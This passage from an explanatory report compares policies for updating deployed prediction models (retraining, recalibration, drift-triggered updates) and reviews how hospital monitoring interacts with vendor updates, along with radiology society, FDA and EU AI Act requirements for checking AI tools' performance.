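They also recommend retraining every six to 12 months. The loan study by Rahman and Tabassum tests whether a fixed schedule is worthwhile. Its fourth policy is to measure each year how far the data have shifted from recent years, then do nothing if the shift is small, recalibrate if it is moderate and calibration has become poor, and retrain if it is large.

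| Policy, 2010–2018 | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when the data shift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Volatility is the average year-to-year change in AUC and calibration error combined. In the cost column, each retraining counts as five units and each recalibration as one.

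Updating only after a shift achieved about three-fifths of the AUC gain from yearly retraining but removed little of the calibration error. For an alert with a fixed threshold, such as the hospital's 20%, yearly recalibration might be the better choice, since it took fewer resources and left a smaller calibration error. However, its calibration fluctuated more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible correction fitted to one year's loans partly follows that year's noise.

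The differences in volatility are too small to justify choosing one policy over another, because the study has only nine yearly results and the confidence intervals overlap. The fourth policy's cost is puzzling, because one retraining and two recalibrations should cost seven units, not 12. The other five may be the initial training, which the study doesn't count for the model that was never updated.

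Each retraining produces a new candidate, so the evaluation has to start again. A model can lose an ability when it is retrained. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Al-Horani and Tadesse give the example of an imaging model that stops recognising rare tumours after training on newer scans. Overall accuracy might hardly change, so the hospital should include rare but serious cases in its reference set.

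Frequent updates can also prevent the alarm from going off. The hospital's CUSUM chart needs about 45 days to detect a one-point rise. If the vendor replaces the model every 28 days and restarts the chart each time, the chart will usually miss a rise of that size. The hospital could keep a second chart running across all updates, with the error rate at the first release as its baseline. It could also compare each new version with the original incumbent as well as with the version it replaces, so that small losses can't accumulate unnoticed.

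### What professional bodies and regulators require

In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They suggest retesting a model on fresh local data at least once a year when continuous monitoring is impractical or a decline would not immediately endanger patients. They also advise retesting whenever the manufacturer issues a new version. The advice is not legally binding, and many users may not follow it. In a survey cited in the statement, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their AI tools' accuracy.

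A yearly test is much better than none, but it can take a long time to reveal a regression. If the hospital's error rate rose by one percentage point just after a test, about 260 extra errors would occur before the next test. The CUSUM chart would detect the rise after about 37 extra errors, including those during the label lag.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model and how it will validate them. It can then make the authorised changes without a new application each time. Al-Horani and Tadesse point out that these plans suit foreseeable updates better than unpredictable drift.

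In September 2025 the FDA also asked for comments, due by December 1, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is for discussion only, not draft or final guidance. As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have followed it with specific monitoring requirements.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. But the EU has amended the Act to postpone most of the duties for such systems. The amendments are in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A summary by the European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Medical devices would normally fall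 into the second group.

The status of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. A timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists post-market monitoring and serious-incident reporting as in force since August 2, 2026. These duties may have little practical effect until the main rules for high-risk systems apply. Systems on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A model that a hospital installs in 2027 and never significantly redesigns could therefore fall outside the rules, although it would still be subject to drift and maintenance changes.

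None of these measures sets a minimum evaluation window or a maximum time for detecting a decline, or requires anyone to keep the old version for comparison. A vendor could therefore follow all of them and still supply a new version that performs worse. The hospital would have to settle these points in its contract, including the right to run the old version for as long as it needs. It should also ask for permission to recalibrate the model, since Davis and colleagues note that vendors' licences may forbid this.
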